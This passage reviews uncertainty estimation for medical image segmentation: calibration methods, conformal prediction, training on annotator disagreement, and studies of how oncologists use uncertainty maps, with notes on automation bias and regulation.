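A threshold on probability is useful only if the probabilities are calibrated. The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides all the activations by one number T before the softmax. Developers choose T on validation scans after training. If the lesion activation exceeds the background activation by 2.2, the network gives lesion a probability of 0.90. With T = 2, the difference falls to 1.1 and the probability falls to 0.75. Dividing by T doesn't change which class is more likely at any pixel, so the mask stays the same.

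Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each prediction with the frequency observed at that level, adjusted so that higher predictions never get lower frequencies. Suppose annotators marked 20%, 50% and 40% of the voxels in three equal-sized groups, ordered from lowest to highest prediction. The last two percentages are out of order, so the method merges those groups and assigns 45% to both.

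Kirscher and colleagues used this to match tumour probabilities to the share of annotators who marked each voxel, with 40 scans that five experts had segmented. Their Dice-based score for agreement with the panel rose slightly, from 0.553 to 0.569. Calibrating to a single annotator instead lowered it to 0.300. Fitting a separate curve to each annotator and averaging the five gave 0.307. This is puzzling because, if each annotator's frequencies rise steadily with the prediction, the average of the five curves is the same as one curve fitted to the average annotator. Some other difference in the fitting may explain part of the gap.

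Developers can also build calibration into training. Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, added average calibration error to the usual Dice and cross-entropy losses:

ACE = (1/M) Σₘ |p̄ₘ − fₘ|

Here p̄ is the average prediction and f is the observed frequency in each of M = 20 bins. The program computes the error for each scan and weights all bins equally, so easy background voxels cannot dominate the error. A "hard" version puts each voxel in one bin, and a "soft" version divides it between neighbouring bins.

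On four datasets, the soft version reduced average calibration error by 33% and lowered Dice by 0.7 percentage points. The hard version reduced the error by 16% and left Dice practically unchanged. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number after training, reduced the error by about 15% on the same data, so the hard version offers little advantage over it. The soft version offers a larger improvement in calibration if a small loss of accuracy is acceptable.

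Barfoot and colleagues switched the loss off for any structure missing from the reference mask, because it tends to soften predictions, which can do harm there. This matters for lung nodules because half the masks in the usual LIDC-IDRI crops are blank, so the loss would be inactive for much of the training.

### Training on the annotators' disagreement

The methods above adjust probabilities, whereas Abutalip, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *LEXU*, train the uncertainty map itself to match the experts' disagreement. They report that the map's correlation with that disagreement was 55% better for whole images and 23% better for pixels than with existing methods, and that the network needs to run only once per scan.

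What appears to be an earlier version of the method, which Abutalip, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *EDUE*, describe in detail, adds an output to each of the five levels of a U-Net's decoder. Every scan therefore gets five masks in one run. The program computes their variance at each pixel and compares it with the variance of the annotators' masks:

loss = α × segmentation loss + β × RMSE(model's variance map, annotators' variance map)

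RMSE is the root mean square error, and α and β set the balance. Four of the outputs also learn from randomly chosen annotators' masks, and the last learns from the average mask.

On retinal photographs with six annotators, the rank correlation between the model's and the experts' total variance was 0.70 for the optic disc and 0.69 for the cup. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.47 and 0.35. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the ensemble was not trained to match the annotators and the spread between its members mainly reflects model uncertainty. The ensemble still had a slightly higher Dice score, 0.874 against 0.856 for the cup, and was slightly better at detecting poor masks.

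The method shows where experts would disagree, using little computation. But its five masks are meant only to produce the right variance, and like a Probabilistic U-Net, it needs masks from several annotators for training. For warnings about bad masks, the results support replacing an ensemble only to save computation.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction gives each pixel a set of labels instead of a single label, with a mathematical guarantee that the set contains the reference label at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. It works with the saved outputs of any network.

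*Uncertainty quantification of U-Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* (Borden, Graham-Knight and colleagues, 2026) applies adaptive prediction sets, a version of conformal prediction, to CT scans for breast radiotherapy. The U-Net labels each pixel as heart, left lung, right lung or background. The method needs calibration scans that annotators have segmented but that were not used in training.

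The program scores each calibration pixel by listing the classes from most to least likely and adding up their probabilities, up to and including the reference label. If the network gives heart 0.6, left lung 0.3 and background 0.1, and the annotator marked left lung, the score is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. For the same set of probabilities, a less likely reference label gives a higher score.

The program then sorts the n scores and takes the one at position

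k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the allowed error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose there are nine calibration pixels with these scores:

0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.78, 0.84, 0.90, 0.94, 0.97, 1.00

For 80% coverage, α is 0.2 and k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold Q is the eighth score, 0.97.

For a new pixel, the program adds classes from most to least probable as long as their total probability stays at or below Q, and it normally keeps at least the most probable class. A pixel with heart at 0.90 and background at 0.09 gets the set {heart}, because adding background would bring the total to 0.99, which is above Q. A pixel with heart at 0.60, background at 0.35 and lungs at 0.05 gets {heart, background}, and the program can show it as uncertain.

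The guarantee assumes that the new pixel comes from the same source as the nine calibration pixels. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth calibration score, in which case the set contains the reference label. The network's probabilities do not have to be calibrated for this to hold, and poor probabilities only make the sets larger. Small calibration sets limit the choice of α. For example, 95% coverage requires at least 19 calibration pixels. With nine, k would be 10, and because there is no tenth score, every set would have to contain all the classes.

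### False hearts

The U-Net of Borden and colleagues had an average IoU of 0.92, but it drew a heart where the reference had none on 3,409 of the 11,860 slices that showed both lungs (28.7%). Both the training data and the overlap scores came only from slices with at least one reference contour.

Some of these hearts counted as false may be real, because a heart that nobody outlined counts as background. The reference contours date from 2001 to 2019, when practice changed considerably, and how much of the heart doctors outline depends on which breast they are treating and how.

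At 90% coverage, the uncertain pixels lay mostly along the edges of organs and in false structures. Borden and colleagues then raised the coverage in small steps from 90% to 99.5%, which makes more pixels uncertain. They measured how fast the certain part of each structure shrank, and false hearts shrank faster than true ones. The researchers then set a threshold at the speed that 90% of the true structures stayed below.

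| | Heart | Left lung | Right lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| False structures removed | 136 of 237 | 324 of 448 | 249 of 373 |
| True structures lost | 94 of 944 | 130 of 1,296 | 129 of 1,290 |

For the heart, the threshold removes 136 errors and creates 94 new ones. This is a net gain of 42 only if both kinds of error matter equally, which is doubtful in radiotherapy, where a missing heart contour could hide the dose that the heart receives. Having a person review the 230 flagged heart contours, 59% of which are false, would be safer than deleting them automatically.

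The coverage guarantee does not apply to this threshold, which is based on an observed difference in how fast structures shrink. Borden and colleagues set the threshold and estimated its benefit on the same predictions, and they say it needs validation on independent data. Commercial products may also not expose the softmax values that the method requires. As one alternative, they mention building the sets from the finished mask.

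### What the guarantee covers

Coverage is an average over all pixels, most of which are background. In a crop of 128 by 128 pixels with a nodule of 28 pixels, prediction sets that contained only background would cover 99.8% of the reference labels but miss the whole nodule. Developers can reduce this problem by calibrating lesion pixels separately or by giving each scan a single score. Scoring whole scans also avoids treating neighbouring pixels as independent evidence. The 2,407 calibration slices in the heart study contain about 630 million pixels, but the calibration and test slices together came from only 138 scans.

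The guarantee also assumes that future scans resemble the calibration scans. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the ranking argument no longer holds, and coverage can fall well below 90%. The threshold stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the drop. The hospital would have to annotate some of the new scans and calibrate again. Until then, it needs a separate check for unfamiliar scans, such as the disagreement among the models in an ensemble.

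Finally, the sets cover the reference annotation, including its errors. If the annotators overlook faint nodules in the calibration scans, a set that contains only background counts as correct. If there are several annotators, the developer must also choose whose labels to cover. Drawing one annotator at random for each calibration scan gives coverage of a randomly chosen annotator's labels. Calibrating to the majority's mask would allow the sets to exclude the label of the one radiologist in four who did not mark the nodule.

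## What clinicians do with uncertainty maps, and what clinical use would require

When a doctor finds a lung nodule on a scan, the decision whether to order another scan depends largely on the nodule's size. Suppose four sampled masks of a solid nodule give diameters of 5, 5, 7 and 8 mm. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary care doctors that relies heavily on the Fleischner Society's 2017 recommendations, gives different advice for each size.

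| Sampled diameter | Share of samples | Advice for a low-risk patient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 50% | No follow-up needed |
| 7 mm | 25% | Repeat CT after 6 to 12 months |
| 8 mm | 25% | Referral to a nodule clinic |

Half the samples reach the 6 mm threshold for follow-up, so the estimated probability of reaching it is 50%. A single averaged mask doesn't show this. If the four outlines are concentric, the ring between 5 and 7 mm lies inside exactly half of them, so the averaged mask is either 5 or 7 mm across, depending on how the program breaks ties. Averaging the diameters gives 6.25 mm, which is above the threshold even though half the samples are below it.

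The 50% matters more for a low-risk patient than for a smoker. For a smoker, the review advises a scan at 12 months even if the nodule is smaller than 6 mm, so reaching 6 mm mostly affects the date of the scan. For a low-risk patient, reaching 6 mm determines whether there is a second scan. The percentage estimates how often an annotator would draw an outline of at least 6 mm, not the probability of cancer, which the review puts below 2% for solid nodules under 8 mm.

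Four samples are also far too few for a reliable percentage, because the standard error of the 50% is 25 points.

The review treats growth of 1.5 mm or more between two scans as significant. Suppose every sampled outline of the same nodule grows by 1 mm, from 5, 5, 7 and 8 mm on the first scan to 6, 6, 8 and 9 mm on a later one. If a program pairs the old and new samples at random, 5 of the 16 possible pairs show growth of at least 1.5 mm, because some pairs compare a tight old outline with a generous new one. The program should keep the drawing style the same on both scans, which a model such as Pionono can do.

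### A treatment threshold from unequal costs

In radiotherapy, someone has to decide which tissue to treat. Let p be the probability that a voxel contains tumour, M the harm of leaving a tumour voxel untreated, and H the harm of irradiating a healthy one. Leaving the voxel out has an expected harm of pM, and treating it has an expected harm of (1 − p)H. Treating is better when

p > H / (H + M)

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5, the same one a program uses when it assigns each voxel to its more likely class. If missing tumour is nine times as bad as treating healthy tissue, the threshold falls to 0.1, and a voxel that only one annotator in four marked should be treated. This assumes that the share of annotators who marked a voxel is a fair estimate of the chance that it contains tumour. If all the annotators draw their outlines too tightly, p is too low and the rule will leave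 some tumour untreated.

The rule also applies to each voxel separately. Suppose a tumour might extend into three places, each with a probability of 8%. All three are below the 0.1 threshold, so the rule excludes them. The chance of missing some tumour is 8% if the extensions always occur together, 22% if they are independent, and 24% if only one can occur at a time. These risks are very different when any missed piece could regrow, but the map of voxel probabilities is the same in all three cases. A planner with whole sampled masks can estimate the risk by counting how many have tumour outside the treated region.

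Radiotherapy planners currently draw the clinical target volume (CTV), the region that may contain cancer too small to see, as a single outline, and international guidance defines it as a yes-or-no boundary. As a step towards a probabilistic CTV, Riani, Ubeira-Gabellini and colleagues (2026), in *Deep ensemble optimized models for probabilistic CTV breast segmentation*, trained six networks on 861 breast cancer patients from one hospital and used the best four to map the fraction of networks that included each voxel. On 100 later patients, the volume that at least one network included was on average 123 cm³ larger than the volume that all four included. A planner who used a threshold of 0.1 would treat all of that extra tissue.

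The percentages on this map show agreement between networks, which need not match the chance that cancer is present. The training data had one clinician's outline per patient, so the networks could agree because they all learned the same habit of that hospital. The 123 cm³ may also be too small because of how the masks were cropped. One of the four networks needed a box around the target, which the researchers took from the clinician's outline. They then cropped the other networks' masks to the same top and bottom slices. The networks' disagreement with the clinicians had been greatest at the top and bottom of the breast and at its outer side.

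The four networks also sometimes agreed with each other but not with the clinician. In nine out of ten patients, the tissue that all four networks included and the clinician left out made up as much as 6.9% of the clinical volume. A map of the networks' disagreement would show no uncertainty in that tissue.

### What four oncologists did with a map

In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing an uncertainty map changes how doctors correct a network's outlines. They believe they were the first to test this in a clinical setting.

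They trained ten networks for the prostate and ten for the rectum, using scans of 434 patients at one Swedish hospital. For each organ, the average of the ten networks' outputs gave the outline, and the standard deviation of their softmax values at each voxel gave the uncertainty. Four oncologists with 7 to 18 years of experience then corrected the outlines for 35 new patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again, this time with the uncertainty shown as a colour overlay from blue (0) to red (0.5). They worked in their usual planning software.

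| Oncologist | Median time without map | Time saved with map |
|---|---|---|
| B | 7 min (estimated) | None (estimated) |
| C | 4.5 min | 0.7 min (15%) |
| D | 7.0 min | 1.0 min (14%) |
| E | 6.0 min | 2.0 min (33%) |

All four made fewer changes to the prostate outline in the second round. The number of edited voxels fell by half where the uncertainty was between 0 and 0.1. The map's largest effect seemed to be in these low-uncertainty areas, although the researchers had expected it to draw attention to the uncertain ones. There was no clear trend for the rectum.

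As a group, the oncologists became slightly less confident in their final prostate outlines, with a score of 0.44 on a scale where 0.5 means no change. Their rating of the network's rectum outlines fell by the same amount. Oncologist E became more confident about both organs. Oncologist D became less confident about both and did not find the map helpful, but still worked faster with it.

Rogowski and colleagues interpret the missing edits as a sign of increased trust in the network. This is plausible, but practice or boredom could also explain some of the saved time and some of the missing edits. The oncologists had always corrected each case once before they saw its map. No group did the second round without a map, and nobody measured how much an oncologist's edits vary from one attempt to the next. The rectum results are slight evidence against this alternative explanation, since boredom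 should have reduced those edits too. But the oncologists also had a map for the rectum, so a general increase in trust should have reduced them as well.

It is also unclear whether the extra reliance was justified. The researchers planted no errors, and they measured edits against the network's own outline because there was no independent reference. The outlines were already very good, with a median Dice score of 0.97 to 0.99 against the corrected versions, and the oncologists were instructed to treat deviations of less than 1 mm in the prostate as negligible. The map saved time without harm if the skipped edits were negligible, but it made the results worse if some of them were needed, and the experiment could not have detected that.

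The colours could also lead an oncologist to skip places where every network is undecided. Rogowski and colleagues describe their measure as a blend of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but it is 0, shown in blue, wherever all ten networks agree, even on a probability of 0.5.

### How to show uncertainty

Huet-Dastarac, van Acht and colleagues asked 16 radiation oncologists and therapists in the Netherlands and Belgium to rate ten ways of displaying uncertainty from 0 to 5 (*Quantifying and visualising uncertainty in deep learning-based segmentation for radiation therapy treatment planning*, 2024). The favourite, with an average of 3.87, was an outline coloured green where the model is confident and red where it is not. A single red or green light for the whole organ scored 3.23, and a colour scale around the outline, similar to Rogowski's, scored 3.11. A percentage for the whole organ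 came last, with 1.73.

Many of the clinicians said they had a "binary mind" and worried that colleagues would interpret percentages differently. Several groups proposed showing a light for each organ first, and the coloured outline only if the light is red. They disagreed about adding the radiation dose to the display. Some thought it was too much information, while others wanted it so they could ignore uncertain edges where a correction would not affect the treatment.

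These are opinions about example pictures, and some participants discussed their answers with each other. Rogowski and colleagues cite a different test in which oncologists liked a rainbow colour scale. The red and green outline also builds a medical decision into the software, because someone has to choose the level at which green turns red. If doctors check blue areas less carefully, they may well do the same with green ones.

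Kohl and colleagues suggested that a doctor could choose among several masks sampled from the Probabilistic U-Net. Most of the clinicians liked the idea of alternative outlines, but they wanted the software to pick the best one and thought that choosing would waste their time. They were asked about alternatives from other models, so they might answer differently if the alternatives represented real disagreement between experts. Still, their answers suggest that sampled masks will be more useful for calculating quantities such as the probability of crossing a size threshold than for offering doctors a choice.

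A map of the model's uncertainty may also differ from a map of where people hesitate. In *Toward uncertainty-aware manual delineation of brain tumours*, Baumgartner, Laslo and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye and mouse movements of 36 radiology professionals as they outlined brain tumours in children. They measured human uncertainty at each point of an outline as the average distance to the other participants' outlines. Faster eye movements were associated with more disagreement. A model that combined behaviour with image features explained 39% of the variation in this disagreement, but most of its predictive power came from the image features. In a separate statistical model, behaviour alone explained only 2%, not counting stable differences between people and scans.

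They also estimated a U-Net's own uncertainty with test-time augmentation, and found no consistent relation between it and the human uncertainty. This is weak evidence about clinical practice, because the participants drew with a mouse that left no visible line, they had one minute per scan, and most had little experience of segmentation. Seven never found the tumour. Nobody in the experiment saw an uncertainty map, so the experiment can't show whether a map would help.

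### Sampled masks on radiotherapy trial data

There is little evidence on the Probabilistic U-Net itself in radiotherapy. Chlap, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty estimation using a 3D probabilistic U-Net for segmentation*, trained a 3D version on data from two clinical trials, one of stomach cancer and one of prostate cancer after surgery. Each trial supplied only ten cases with outlines from several observers. For another 50 patients per trial, they sampled up to 50 masks for each patient and compared the closest one with a single observer's outline. Dice scores for these comparisons averaged 0.70 in the stomach trial and 0.75 in the prostate trial.

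These scores are low for a best match out of 50, and in practice nobody would know which mask was closest. A doctor who started from one of these masks would often have to redraw much of it. Chlap and colleagues had more promising results when they added ensembles and dropout to estimate model uncertainty. Both estimates correlated significantly with the Dice score, so they could help identify patients for whom the model should not be used.

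A preliminary abstract in the 2026 congress book of the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology (ESTRO) reports that a Probabilistic U-Net matched the variation between annotators better than softmax probabilities or test-time augmentation did. But the Probabilistic U-Net ranked last in the larger comparison by Christensen and colleagues, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the ESTRO result will hold for its own scans.

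### A system in use in Bangladesh

*Anatomy-Change-Aware Bidirectional Selective State-Space Memory* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system already used in routine care at Bangladesh Medical University. The system outlines tumours and organs in the chest, and an oncologist reviews and approves every outline before treatment. A single network produces both the outlines and a confidence value for each voxel, and the software flags voxels with a confidence below 0.7.

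In the reader study, 17 oncologists outlined the same 305 patients with and without the system. They opened the uncertainty view in 88% of the cases they outlined with the system.

| Experience | Time without AI | Time with AI | IoU without AI | IoU with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 155 min | 31 min | 0.861 | 0.925 |
| 10 to 15 years | 96 min | 19 min | 0.905 | 0.949 |
| 20 years or more | 52 min | 13 min | 0.949 | 0.970 |

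The system clearly saved a lot of time and brought the outlines closer to those of an expert panel. But no group had the network's outlines without the uncertainty view, so the study can't show that the view helped. The 88% shows that the oncologists were interested in the view or that it was easy to open.

The network's unedited outlines had an IoU of 0.923. The junior oncologists spent half an hour per patient editing them and raised the IoU by 0.002. The most experienced group reached 0.970, so there was room for improvement. The juniors may have left errors in place, or made as many bad corrections as good ones. Their average confidence rose from 0.57 to 0.84, and they consulted a colleague in 14% of cases instead of 52%. Consulting less often would be sensible if the outlines they no longer asked about were correct, but Ahmed and colleagues do not report whether they were.

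The most experienced oncologists accepted 65.7% of the network's outlines without editing, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. If those outlines were of average quality, the group's mean IoU could not exceed 0.95, even if every other outline were perfect. The accepted outlines may have been much better than average, or the oncologists may have rated some as acceptable and then edited them anyway.

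Ahmed and colleagues also tested the network on 112 patients from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The average IoU fell from 0.932 to 0.908, and the calibration error rose from 0.0095 to 0.020. Both changes are small, which is encouraging, but the hospital is in the same country as the others, and hospitals elsewhere may differ more.

### When a map makes review worse

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. A map can reduce the number of errors that reach the patient only if the errors it reveals outnumber those that doctors miss because they trust it. Suppose a doctor without a map catches 80% of a network's errors. With a map, the doctor catches 95% of the errors in flagged areas but only 40% of those elsewhere. If the map flags a share f of the errors, the doctor catches

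0.95f + 0.40(1 − f)

The doctor catches more than 80% of errors, the rate without a map, only if the map flags at least 73% of them. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the map might flag 90%, and the doctor would catch about 90% of all errors. If a new scanner reduced the flagged share to 50%, the doctor would catch only 68% and would see nothing on the screen to indicate the change. These catch rates are invented, and no study discussed above measured the real ones.

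Segmentation errors sometimes occur where the reported uncertainty is low. Kallehauge, Ren and Lassen-Ramshad (2026), in *Improving confidence in MRI-based auto-segmentation via uncertainty assessment*, compared two network designs on brain scans from 15 test patients. For the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, the newer design's epistemic uncertainty, measured by disagreement between networks, was about 2,000 times lower, but its Dice score was also slightly lower (0.61 versus 0.63). They regard the newer design as more trustworthy, partly because its probabilities for this structure were better calibrated. But a doctor who relied on epistemic uncertainty would get much less warning of errors with the newer design, even though its outlines were slightly less accurate.

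In both designs, the chiasm also had much lower epistemic uncertainty than the brainstem, even though the networks outlined the brainstem far better, with a Dice score of 0.94. This may be because the chiasm is tiny. Whatever the cause, a single warning threshold for all organs would lead the doctor to check the brainstem instead of the chiasm.

Local outlining practice matters as well as the scanner. Rogowski and colleagues point out that their networks learned from outlines by oncologists at the same hospital. A hospital with different drawing rules could get outlines that are consistently wrong by its own standards but show low uncertainty throughout, which would make its doctors overconfident in them.

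There is still a reasonable case for showing maps. Doctors must already review every automatic outline, often quickly. In online adaptive radiotherapy, they correct outlines while the patient waits on the treatment table, so saving one or two minutes is useful. The case is strongest for experienced oncologists using a network trained at their own hospital, since those are the conditions Rogowski and colleagues tested. It is much weaker for junior doctors, who are less likely to notice an error that the map doesn't mark. One oncologist in that study similarly worried that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas.

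### What a hospital should test first

A better experiment would have doctors review the same network outlines with and without the map, in random order. Some outlines should contain planted errors, including some in areas of low uncertainty, and a separate panel should decide which edits were needed. The main result would be the number of serious errors left after review, with time as a secondary result.

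The effect of uncertainty maps on treatment also needs testing. Riani et al., Kallehauge et al. and Ahmed et al. all leave effects on radiation dose to future work, and none of the studies in this section shows that an uncertainty map improved a patient's outcome. A planner can start by taking a finished treatment plan, calculating the dose to each of 50 sampled tumour masks, and counting how many receive the prescribed dose. If 45 do, the other five show where the plan depends on an uncertain edge. If an uncertain edge doesn't change the dose in any of the samples, it probably needs no correction.

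Regulators have started to address some of these questions. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, recommends what documentation companies should submit for medical devices that use AI. It covers devices from design to maintenance after sale, and has appendices on usability testing and on model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, names automation bias in its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. A company that adds an uncertainty map should therefore test how doctors behave when they use it, as well as how accurate the map is.

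Each hospital also needs to check such a system before using it. Borden and colleagues propose that medical physicists or oncologists examine uncertainty maps (in their case, from conformal prediction) alongside overlap scores when they test new contouring software. The hospital should run this check on its own scans, with outlines drawn under its own rules, and repeat it whenever the scanner, software or drawing rules change.

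After installation, staff should keep reviewing a random sample of outlines that the software did not flag. If doctors look closely only at the flagged ones, they will rarely find the errors that the map misses. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if 100 unflagged outlines contain no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.
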